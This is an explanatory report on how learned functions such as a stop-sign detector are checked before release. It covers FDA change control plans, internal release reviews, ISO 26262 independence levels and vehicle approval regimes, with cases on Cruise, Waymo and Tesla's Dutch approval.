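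In Zhao's proposal, software checks the results against a written policy and blocks a release that does not comply. This would stop a hurried team from shipping an untested version. But the software can check only what is in the policy. If the policy for a prostate tool covered only missed cancers and false alarms, the software could approve a version that found every cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

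### Approving changes in advance

An outside authority cannot easily repeat its full review each time a company retrains a model. If every improvement needs a new application, the company may leave a known weakness in place for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA authorises the changes it describes before the company makes them (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

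According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. Suppose a company sells a tool that detects diabetic eye disease and expects clinics to buy a new type of camera. Its plan could cover the following points.

| Part of the plan | What the company could write |
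|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the model so that it also works with images from the new camera. |
| Method | Collect images from at least five clinics, have specialists label them, and release the model only if it meets fixed limits on missed disease and false alarms for every type of camera. |
| Impact | More clinics can use the tool, but the new model may do worse on older cameras, so the company tests those again and keeps the old version available. |

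The company could then release the retrained model without a new application if it followed the plan. If it also wanted the tool to detect glaucoma, it would very probably need a new application, because the plan does not mention that disease.

The FDA first issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance explains how the agency reviews a plan under each of its main approval routes, what the company must do about labelling and quality management, and when a change still needs a new submission. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

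Under such a plan, the FDA relies on the company's future tests without first seeing the results, so the acceptance limits are very important. A plan that only required the average score to stay the same could allow a model that is better on new cameras but worse on old ones. The limits should apply to each group of patients and each type of equipment for which an error could cause harm.

Even a good test can become less reliable when a company repeats it on new versions of a model. Suppose each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests 20 of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts.

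## What do internal quality and safety teams check before release?

A limit on the number of test attempts works only if somebody counts them, because the report can look exactly the same whether a detector passed on its first attempt or its twentieth. A quality assessor asks how many signs the detector missed, as a test engineer would, but also how many earlier versions failed and who decided to keep trying.

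Questions like these fall under the company's quality management system, which governs how people approve, record and change their work. Four of these questions apply to almost any learned function.

| Question | What could happen without an answer |
|---|---|
| Who approved this data set? | Each team assumes that another has checked it, and nobody notices that it contains no heavy rain. |
| Can the team reproduce the training run? | The team finds wrong labels after release and cannot tell how they affected the detector. |
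| Which model version produced this result? | The company releases version 3.2 because version 3.1 passed its test. |
| Who may change the model? | An engineer raises the confidence threshold to stop false alarms, and the detector misses more signs than it did in testing. |

Internal teams can check much of an ordinary software release through version control of the code. For neural networks, version control also has to cover the training data, the network's design and the learning algorithm. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports that NASA-sponsored work reached this conclusion in 2006.

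Reproducing a training run exactly can be difficult even with complete records, because processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. A second run might produce a detector with the same score but different mistakes. The company therefore has to keep the released model file as well as the instructions for making it.

### One detector in a release review

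The following review of version 3.2 of the stop-sign detector is invented, but AMLAS requires the first three records the reviewer asks for: a data log, a development log and the results of independent verification.

The reviewer first compares the hash of the file that will go into the car with the hash in the verification report. The hashes differ because the testers ran the model before it was converted to TensorFlow Lite. The team has to repeat the tests on the converted file.

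The data log lists where the images came from, who labelled them, who approved them and what changed afterwards. It shows that the data manager approved the training set on 2 March and that a labeller corrected 400 boxes on 10 March. The development log shows that training began on 5 March. Only by comparing the two logs can the team see that the detector learned from 400 boxes that the company now considers wrong. The team may be able to justify keeping the model if nearly all the errors were on parking signs, but it should probably retrain the model if they were on stop signs.

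The reviewer also checks the development log for the reasons behind the team's choices. The team trained 14 candidate models and chose one with slightly more false detections than the runner-up but fewer missed signs. This trade-off is a good reason for the choice if someone has worked out what each kind of error would make the car do. The best overall score would not be a good reason, because the score does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

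In the verification report, version 3.2 of the detector missed one of 947 signs, the most the test plan allowed. But version 3.1 had failed on the same signs, and the developers had used its misses to improve version 3.2. The signs are now development data, so the company needs new ones. At 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, finding another 947 takes more than 4,700 miles of driving.

The reviewer next reads the list of known weaknesses, which includes low sun and notes that the vehicle engineers have been told. The reviewer asks which engineer accepted the problem and how the car will handle it. An empty list would have been more worrying, since the testers had just seen the detector miss a sign.

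The last record is the change plan, which names the people who may retrain the model and the tests they must repeat. It should also state which results during use would reopen the review. In an example from *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026), a detector's failure to detect a person in five successive frames would trigger a search for the cause.

The reviewer refuses the release until the detector passes a test on new signs. The company can no longer rely on its main evidence that version 3.2 is safe, although nothing in the records shows that it is dangerous.

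Automatic release checks like those Nirujan and colleagues reviewed could have caught the mismatched hash and the dates in the two logs, but they could not easily have assessed whether the reason for choosing a candidate was good.

### How independent must the reviewer be?

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls its independent checks confirmation measures. In a confirmation review, someone checks whether an important document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, meets the standard. In a functional safety audit, someone checks whether the team followed the required processes. In a functional safety assessment, someone judges whether the product achieves functional safety and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

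The standard defines four levels of independence.

| Level | Is the check required? | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Recommended | Someone other than the person who did the work |
| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the person who did the work |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the team, with a different direct manager |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release |

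The checks depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Engineers set it by combining how severe the possible harm is, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen and how well the driver could prevent it. Below A, normal quality management is enough. For a fault that stops the detector from reporting signs, engineers might choose B or C for a car with an attentive driver and D for one with nobody at the wheel.

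For ASIL D, the functional safety assessment needs a reviewer at level I3. ASIL C needs I2, ASIL B needs only I0, and ASIL A has no such requirement. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 in every case. That analysis sets the ASIL, so a mistake in it could relax all the later checks.

An I3 reviewer for the stop-sign detector could not report to the manager who answers for its launch date. The reviewer would still have to work out how to apply the standard to a neural network. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish vehicle companies, whose experts asked what test coverage means for a network and whether a wrong answer could count as a hardware failure. The second question matters because ISO 26262 sets numerical failure targets for hardware but not for software. One practitioner interviewed by Heyn and colleagues called the standard's approach to software "completely process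 oriented". ISO/PAS 8800 now gives reviewers more guidance on AI, but the company still has to choose and defend its own limits.

Some companies assign the safety requirement to a runtime monitor and develop the detector under normal quality management. The reviewer then has to check that a fault in the detector cannot disturb the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory. Because the detector gets less scrutiny, the company also needs strong evidence that the monitor catches the detector's dangerous misses.

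### What the AI management standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a system to manage an organisation's work with AI. A company that adopts it has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, and control data, suppliers and changes. Adoption is voluntary. An outside auditor can certify the company's management system, but the certificate does not cover any particular model.

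The European standard EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) has a narrower purpose. It sets out a quality management system for meeting the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the EU's Official Journal had published the standard's reference. Under EU product law, this generally means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

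That presumption makes EN 18286 more useful to a regulated company than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the presumption concerns how the company works, not how often its model fails. It also matters less to car makers than to many other companies, because the AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle-approval law. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so companies still have some time to prepare.

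Outsiders have had trouble following how Europe writes these standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked to be more open about the process.

### Why do internal teams refuse or delay?

Researchers have mostly studied these checks by asking practitioners. In July and August 2017, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features that use machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it. A reviewer with no knowledge of machine learning could meet level I3 without knowing what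 to ask.

Later studies used interviews, including the ten by Heyn and colleagues (2023) described earlier. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) drew on 37 interviews about machine-learning software in general and identified 18 recurring problems. They traced most of these to missing tools, organisational difficulties or limited knowledge.

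The newest studies again cover safety-critical products. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about systems that let cars perceive their surroundings. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical AI.

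One reason for delay is that the written specification is missing or out of date. Four of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees lacked guidelines for selecting data, and some selection followed undocumented habits. Saeeda and Abraham describe how requirements become outdated when teams retrain models, replace sensors or add functions. If a new camera has a longer range but the requirement still refers to the old range, a reviewer cannot tell which behaviour the tests should confirm. Saeeda and Abraham suggest keeping a register of overdue updates and tests. They also link the backlog to late certification, but they largely inferred this from what people told them about changing requirements.

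Failures are harder to deal with when nobody can explain them. When ordinary software fails, engineers usually find the faulty code, fix it and show the reviewer the fix. In Heyn and colleagues' study, interviewees who had only a black box could not describe how it might fail. The problem is worse when one network does everything from reading the camera image to controlling the car. A participant in Gopinath and colleagues' study called this a "pixel to torque" problem, because a wrong movement could come from the image, the training data or the model. Teams then look for the cause by experiment. If the stop-sign detector misses a sign and a retrained version finds it, the reviewer still does not know whether retraining removed the cause or only changed the answer for that sign.

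Responsibility for finding a defect's cause may also be unclear. Gopinath and colleagues found that teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. In a release review, every manager could truthfully approve their own part while the defect remained in the product.

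Suppliers can withhold evidence from even a well-organised reviewer. A car maker that receives a model without its training data cannot check whether its test images were also in the supplier's training set. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", where lineage means a traceable record of the data's origin and changes. Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive secrecy, but a supplier has commercial reasons to refuse. An independent assessor who can inspect the data and report to the car maker may be a workable compromise.

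Teams also disagree about what counts as passing. The experts in Borg and colleagues' workshops asked which measures of accuracy should go into the requirements and serve as targets for testing. In 2025, an engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a new version can be allowed to do worse in one respect if it improves in a more important one. This is reasonable, but it requires someone to decide which aspects of performance are more important.

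For example, the detector described earlier missed 20% of signs in heavy fog and 0.5% of the rest. If a new version misses 10% in heavy fog and 0.7% otherwise, the developers can say that they have halved the miss rate in the detector's worst condition. But if heavy fog affects 1% of signs, the overall miss rate rises from about 0.7% to 0.8%. Without a rule agreed before the test, the reviewer has to rely on their own opinion to accept or reject the new version.

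The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all except Côté and colleagues' work come from Swedish research groups with close ties to the same car industry, and the people who agree to interviews may be those with the most complaints. The studies record what practitioners find difficult, but not how many releases their companies refused or why. They support the five explanations as common problems but don't provide a basis for ranking them.

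### Do good records prove anything about the model?

Many engineers object that a company can keep perfect records of a bad detector. In Borg and colleagues' survey, process guidelines ranked fourth of five proposed ways to make verification easier, while simulated tests ranked first. Locherer and colleagues also argue that AI developers need to justify why the chosen technology is good enough for its particular use, in addition to meeting a list of requirements.

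Gopinath and colleagues report two cases that support the objection. In one, a team collected data on 10,000 crashes from vehicles on the road. The most severe crashes destroyed the recording equipment, so the data was missing the 10% of crashes that the participant estimated accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. Even a complete and accurate log of the collected crashes might not have revealed this gap.

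In the other case, a team had too many labels to check by hand, so it trained a model on them and rechecked the labels that differed most from the model's predictions. This finds many mistakes. But if the labellers always made the same mistake, the model would learn to predict it, and the team would not recheck those labels even though its records would show that it had checked all the data.

The reply is that test results depend on records. Suppose a detector that only just exceeds the permitted miss rate has a 5% chance of passing a properly run test. Because the records are poor, there is also a 10% chance that the testers used the wrong version or images from the training set. In the worst case, the detector then passes for certain. Its overall chance of passing is:

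0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

Testing more signs could reduce the 5% but would never bring the total below 10%. If better records cut the chance of a mix-up from 10% to 1%, the total would fall to about 6%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company cannot make up for poor records with a larger test.

Records cannot replace the test either, because they do not show how many signs the detector misses. The objection is therefore valid against companies that offer procedures as proof of safety, but it does not justify dropping the procedures.

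Reviewers should be selective about the records they ask for, because keeping records takes time that engineers could spend on testing. They can judge whether a record is needed by asking what they would do if it were missing or wrong. A reviewer should stop the release if the hash of the tested model is missing, but can probably let it go ahead without the minutes of a weekly progress meeting.

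## What do authorities ask for before a vehicle may drive itself?

A car whose detector has passed the company's own release review may still need a government's permission. In Europe, a national authority examines new types of vehicles and systems before anyone can sell them, and grants type approval to those that meet the rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, draws this contrast when explaining its approval of a Tesla system, the disputed case described below.

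Type approval requires the developer to convince an outside authority before the first sale. Under self-certification, the developer decides whether the vehicle is ready to sell but may have to defend that decision after a crash, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall. Both kinds of authority judge a vehicle or a whole driving system, so they see the safety argument for a stop-sign detector only as part of a larger argument.

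The rules also depend on whether a person or a system is driving. A driver assistance system may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person has to watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving while it is on. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, warns that the two can look nearly identical to drivers (ETSC's *Briefing*). A missed stop sign is more dangerous in an automated car, because nobody in it has to watch for the sign.

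| Rules for automated driving | Who decides | Standard of safety | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | Scenario tests, an audit of safety management, reports from use |
| UN regulation agreed in 2026 | A national approval authority | No unreasonable risk, and at least as good as a competent and careful driver | A safety case, an audit, three kinds of test, reports from use |
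| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State for Transport | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Evidence that the vehicle meets a set of safety principles |
| US federal law | The manufacturer, with NHTSA checking afterwards | Federal vehicle standards and no unreasonable risk | The manufacturer's own certification, then crash reports |

### The EU's limited roads and tested scenarios

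Regulation 2022/1426 was Europe's first type-approval framework for automated driving. The manufacturer states the operating domain, for example a shuttle route in one town, and the approval covers only that domain. The authority tests the vehicle in scenarios such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also audits the safety management system, which is the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety problems that occur in use.

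Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, notes that scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves, not how its components work. This makes sense for a car whose learned functions nobody can read line by line. But if the car stops at a sign in a test, the authority can't tell whether the detector found the sign or the map supplied it. A few successful stops are also little evidence of how often the car would miss a sign.

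The regulation's indicative acceptance criterion is one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can justify another measure. By the zero-failure formula, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a hundred vehicles 34 years of running day and night. The authority therefore has to rely on the company's reasoning and simulations as well as tests.

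### One safety case for many countries

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use and record safety-relevant data, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They also need a safety case covering the entire driving task, supported by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

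When the drafts were before the forum in March, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, GlobalAutoRegs reports. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities would judge whether the simulations are credible and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

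A safety case suits learned functions better than a short list of manoeuvres, which a developer could train for. But the authority needs much more knowledge of machine learning to assess one than to time a manoeuvre or check a braking limit. For instance, the examiner has to notice that a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 doesn't establish that a detector finds signs in 95% of frames.

Countries adopted the same rules under two international agreements with different effects. Under the 1958 agreement, member countries accept each other's approvals without further checks, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. A country that votes for a regulation under the 1998 agreement must put it through its own rule-making process, which may end without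 a rule.

Mutual recognition saves companies from repeating an assessment in dozens of countries. It also means a weak assessment in one country can allow a car onto the roads of many others. Two competent authorities could reasonably disagree about the same safety case, and a company can choose where to apply.

The version with mutual recognition, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under the notice from the United Nations (2026), and the forum's officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The EU can make a UN regulation mandatory or accept it as an alternative to its own rules, according to the European Commission (2025).

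### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State will use to decide whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The government consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary (2026), authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and should make roads safer.

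Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and road signs, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and behave predictably. Another principle says that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. This covers cases where average safety improves but cyclists become less safe.

None of the principles has a numerical target. A vehicle should comply with signs, but the draft does not give an acceptable number of missed stop signs, even though no detector will find them all. It is reasonable to leave numbers out, because a limit that suits a slow shuttle may be wrong for a motorway lorry, and a company might optimise for the number and neglect everything else. Without numbers, however, a developer cannot know in advance what will be enough, and two assessors could reach different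 decisions on the same evidence.

The comparison with human drivers could supply a number, but the draft makes the comparison difficult. It says the drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, and the roads should be comparable. As noted earlier, Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers. A developer could test drivers and the detector at the same junctions to measure how often each misses signs, but would still need to estimate how many crashes those misses cause.

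### What the United States leaves to the company

US federal standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and California requires separate permits for testing and for commercial service. A company can therefore comply with federal law without showing federal regulators a safety case.

The main American standard for such a safety case is UL 4600, which the safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It is voluntary and covers the whole autonomous vehicle. Its long lists of topics that the safety case has to address include training data, maintenance and the behaviour of people near the vehicle. The developer either addresses each item or explains why it does not apply, and an independent assessor checks the result.

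UL 4600 is useful mainly for finding omissions. A developer could follow both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 and still forget that a garage may tilt the camera. A prompt about maintenance would catch this. But the standard does not set the acceptable level of risk, so a company could conform to it by arguing well for a limit that the public would find too lenient.

The federal position may change. The United States voted for the UN rules, and a document that NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October 2026 lists a safety case and a safety management system as potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The list does not require anyone to submit either.

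### What Waymo has published

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, in the way it drives, and in how the service is run, such as how staff help a stranded car. Before each release, the company predicts how safe the new software will be, and it later compares the prediction with what happens on the road. The paper also discusses how credible the argument and its evidence are.

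*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, mentioned earlier for its 12 readiness criteria, is also Waymo's work. Together, the two papers let outsiders criticise the method. They might ask, for example, whether the criteria would expose a fault that causes few crashes, nearly all of them involving children. The papers describe how Waymo decides, but they leave out most of the limits, results and disagreements behind any particular release.

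An outside auditor with access to those records could close part of the gap without making them public. The auditor would have to examine the evidence for a particular release to draw any conclusion about the cars that run it, because confirming that Waymo follows its published method checks only the process. Waymo's low crash rates are strong evidence of another kind, but they became available only after the cars had driven millions of miles.

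### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under California permits. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. A pedestrian-detection test would not have revealed this problem, because the hazard came from what the car did after the collision.

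California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's staff had tried to show officials a video of the crash, but connection problems interrupted it, and the staff did not mention the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

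A permit that an authority can suspend within weeks is valuable protection when tests before approval cannot find every hazard. This protection works only if the authority learns what happened. California depended on the company to provide the video and describe it honestly, just when the company had the most to lose.

### Tesla's driving system in Europe

In 2026, RDW approved a Tesla driver-assistance system that the company then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. Sensors check the driver's eyes and whether their hands are free.

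The existing UN rules for such systems, Regulation No. 171, do not fit Tesla's design well. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by two RDW officials, describes two problems with "end-to-end" systems, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Engineers sometimes cannot hold such a model to the specific limits in the rules, and traditional tests are hard to repeat exactly.

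Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why its system conflicts with the existing rules and present test results that prove the system is at least as safe as one that meets them. One country can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory. Other countries may recognise it, and a committee of all member states, the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, decides whether the approval applies throughout the EU.

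Tesla announced in November 2025 that RDW had committed to approving its system in February 2026, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). RDW (2025) replied that Tesla was only due to show by then that the system met the requirements. RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the main evidence for the approval. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs, and testing on tracks and public roads took over 3,000 hours. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and RDW's own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. Test vehicles with the system were compared with recent Tesla models without it.

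### What ETSC asked and what RDW answered

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). In June it urged ministers in other countries not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered a shorter list of questions (*Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"*, 2026). The table sets some of ETSC's concerns beside RDW's public statements.

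| ETSC's concern | What RDW has stated publicly |
|---|---|
| No public evidence shows that the system is safer than the emergency braking and lane-keeping aids that EU law already requires. | The system makes a positive contribution to safety when drivers use it correctly. Some of the manufacturer's information is commercially sensitive. |
| NHTSA is investigating the US version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras are impaired. | The European and US versions are not comparable. |
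| Drivers may become less attentive over months of use. | The car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. |
| RDW may not have tested the system at night. | Tests covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. |
| Someone has to watch how the system performs after approval. | Tesla reports every month instead of every year, and RDW can investigate or impose measures. |

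RDW's comparison with Teslas that lack the system is relevant to ETSC's main question, because those cars have the aids that European safety rules require. But RDW has not published the result. It would also need to explain who drove the test vehicles, since a trained test driver may supervise the system better than a customer does in everyday driving.

A distance of 1.8 million kilometres is short for comparing crashes. At the human crash rate quoted earlier for Phoenix, 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance. That is too few to detect a moderate improvement, so the comparison probably relied mainly on milder events such as hard braking. If so, the assessor would have to show that fewer of those events means fewer injuries.

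RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the Phoenix rate, human drivers would have had about 29 injury crashes over that distance, though Dutch roads are different, so this is only a rough guide. The cars could have done extremely well, "relevant" could exclude many crashes, or the system could have been off for much of the distance. In its statement, RDW did not define "relevant" or say how far the cars drove with the system on.

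RDW's reply about the US version is partly reasonable, because different software can have different faults. For the same reason, good results from American roads would be weak evidence that the European version is safe. But the two versions could still share a weakness from their common design, such as cameras that work poorly in low sun, so RDW would strengthen its case by publishing how the European version performed in the conditions NHTSA is investigating.

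The dispute is partly about what evidence was required for approval. Article 39 requires safety equivalent to that provided by the rules from which Tesla wants an exemption. ETSC asks for evidence that cars with the system are safer than cars without one, a stricter test that Tesla could fail while still meeting Article 39. However, RDW invited the stricter test by stating that the system makes a positive contribution to road safety.

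Reuters reported in June that Tesla had overstated safety data in its application to RDW. RDW replied that it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also done its own tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*. Independent tests are a good check on how the car behaves in ordinary traffic, but they help less with rare failures. Even 3,000 hours is very little for detecting those, so the company's much larger data set matters most.

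### The speed limit and the vote

Tesla answered two other objections by changing the product. Germany's transport ministry considered the old name somewhat misleading, and drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla dropped the name and asked RDW to approve a 10% cap, which RDW did in November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Germany's transport minister had backed rapid EU approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

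On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the cap lowers the highest setting from 75 to 55 km/h, which cuts the stopping distance from about 72 metres to 39 with the gentle braking assumed earlier. But according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, Sweden's transport administration had asked the committee to vote against the system unless Tesla removed the feature. The cap does not meet that condition, because drivers could still set the car to exceed the limit.

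The committee discussed the system on 30 June and 6 October without voting. Its draft agenda for 15 December 2026 allows a vote for the first time but doesn't require one, and the outcome was still open at the beginning of that month. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population, and adding Germany would bring the total to 47.1% (Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026)). Adding France as well would make 14 countries with 62.4%, still short of both thresholds. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France has refused to authorise the system as it stands, whereas Tesla Mag says the government has not made its position public. Countries that recognised the Dutch approval can still vote against it.

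If the committee rejects the system, RDW has to withdraw its approval within six months, as SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) explains, and drivers elsewhere would lose the function too. If it agrees, the Commission has to start adapting the general rules to the new technology. ETSC objects that countries should first settle the rules for hands-free city driving in the open UN process, rather than in a closed committee through an exemption for one company. An earlier Article 39 approval, for Ford's BlueCruise, covered only certain motorways, while Tesla's system works on many more types of road.

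### Does approval move the uncertainty onto the road?

Eriksson argues that type approval under the EU's rules for automated driving leaves uncertainty unresolved. Limits on the operating domain and scenario tests reduce it, but much of the checking happens on public roads, both before and after the vehicle goes on sale. Regulators and companies then keep adjusting the rules and the technology, and in Eriksson's account the public become subjects of a growing experiment.

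Eriksson's reason, beyond company secrecy and the difficulty of interpreting a neural network, is that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle meets other road users. Two cautious automated cars might each wait for the other at a junction, or cyclists might learn that the cars always give way and start riding in front of them. A laboratory test of a single car would not show either problem.

The arithmetic supports a large part of the argument. If the target is one death in 10 million hours, no authority can observe enough driving before approval to confirm it. Any rule that permits automated cars will therefore let them onto the road with some uncertainty about their safety. The same is true of new human drivers, who pass a short test and gain most of their experience in traffic. But a fault in an automated car can affect the whole fleet, unlike a new driver's bad habit.

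Approval can resolve some kinds of uncertainty before a vehicle reaches the public. A scenario test can show that a car fails to brake for a child, and an audit can show that nobody investigates near misses. The authority can then refuse approval. Faults may still remain unknown after approval, but a narrow operating domain limits how many people they can affect. A shuttle on one route exposes fewer people than a car sold across a continent.

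The Tesla case partly fits Eriksson's description, but it is only an indirect test because the system is driver assistance and came through a different legal route. More than 70,000 drivers were using it by 1 September in the first five countries alone, according to Tesla Europe data that SicurAUTO.it quotes from ETSC. RDW increased the reporting, and Tesla changed the speed margin while customers were already using the system. Tesla made that change because of pressure from governments, not because of a published finding from the monthly reports.

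Monitoring is a better safeguard when someone independent can examine what went wrong. An approval authority that investigates a system it approved may have to criticise its own decision. ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the American bodies that investigate crashes involving these systems, and it wants such investigators to publish their findings. Britain's Act does provide for inspectors to investigate incidents with automated vehicles.

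An approval authority could answer much of Eriksson's objection by stating publicly, before the first sale, what counts as an incident, how it will measure the distance driven with the system on, and how many incidents would make it suspend the approval. Other road users would still not have agreed to take part, but they could check whether the authority was keeping to its limit.

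## What do authorities ask for in aircraft, medical devices, machinery and nuclear plants?

Aviation authorities have started with learned functions whose failure would do little harm, and they have not yet agreed how a developer could justify the most critical ones. This is more cautious than the approach to Tesla's driving system, which customers were already using while governments argued about the evidence for it.

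### Aircraft: EASA begins with the rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves new aircraft designs in the EU, as the FAA does in the United States. Aircraft engineers give each piece of software an assurance level based on what its failure could cause. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level D covers minor ones. For machine-learning functions, EASA adds a second scale based on how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) described this scale to Asian and Pacific authorities in September. The examples in the table are invented.

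| EASA level | What the function does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting maintenance records in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Suggesting a cruising altitude to the pilot |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts while a person oversees it | Changing course around a storm while the pilot watches |
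| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Choosing a landing site for a drone that nobody is watching |

A function has a level on both scales. A display that points out nearby aircraft is only level 1 on EASA's scale, but it would need a high assurance level if pilots flying in cloud had no other way to find those aircraft.

EASA's central demand is learning assurance, which means enough planned, systematic work to give confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies, describes what this involves. The applicant writes requirements for the data, keeps records that link each model to its data and training run, and measures performance on independent data. It must also show that moving the model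 to the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. Pilots need explanations they can use during a flight, and accident investigators need recorded data afterwards.

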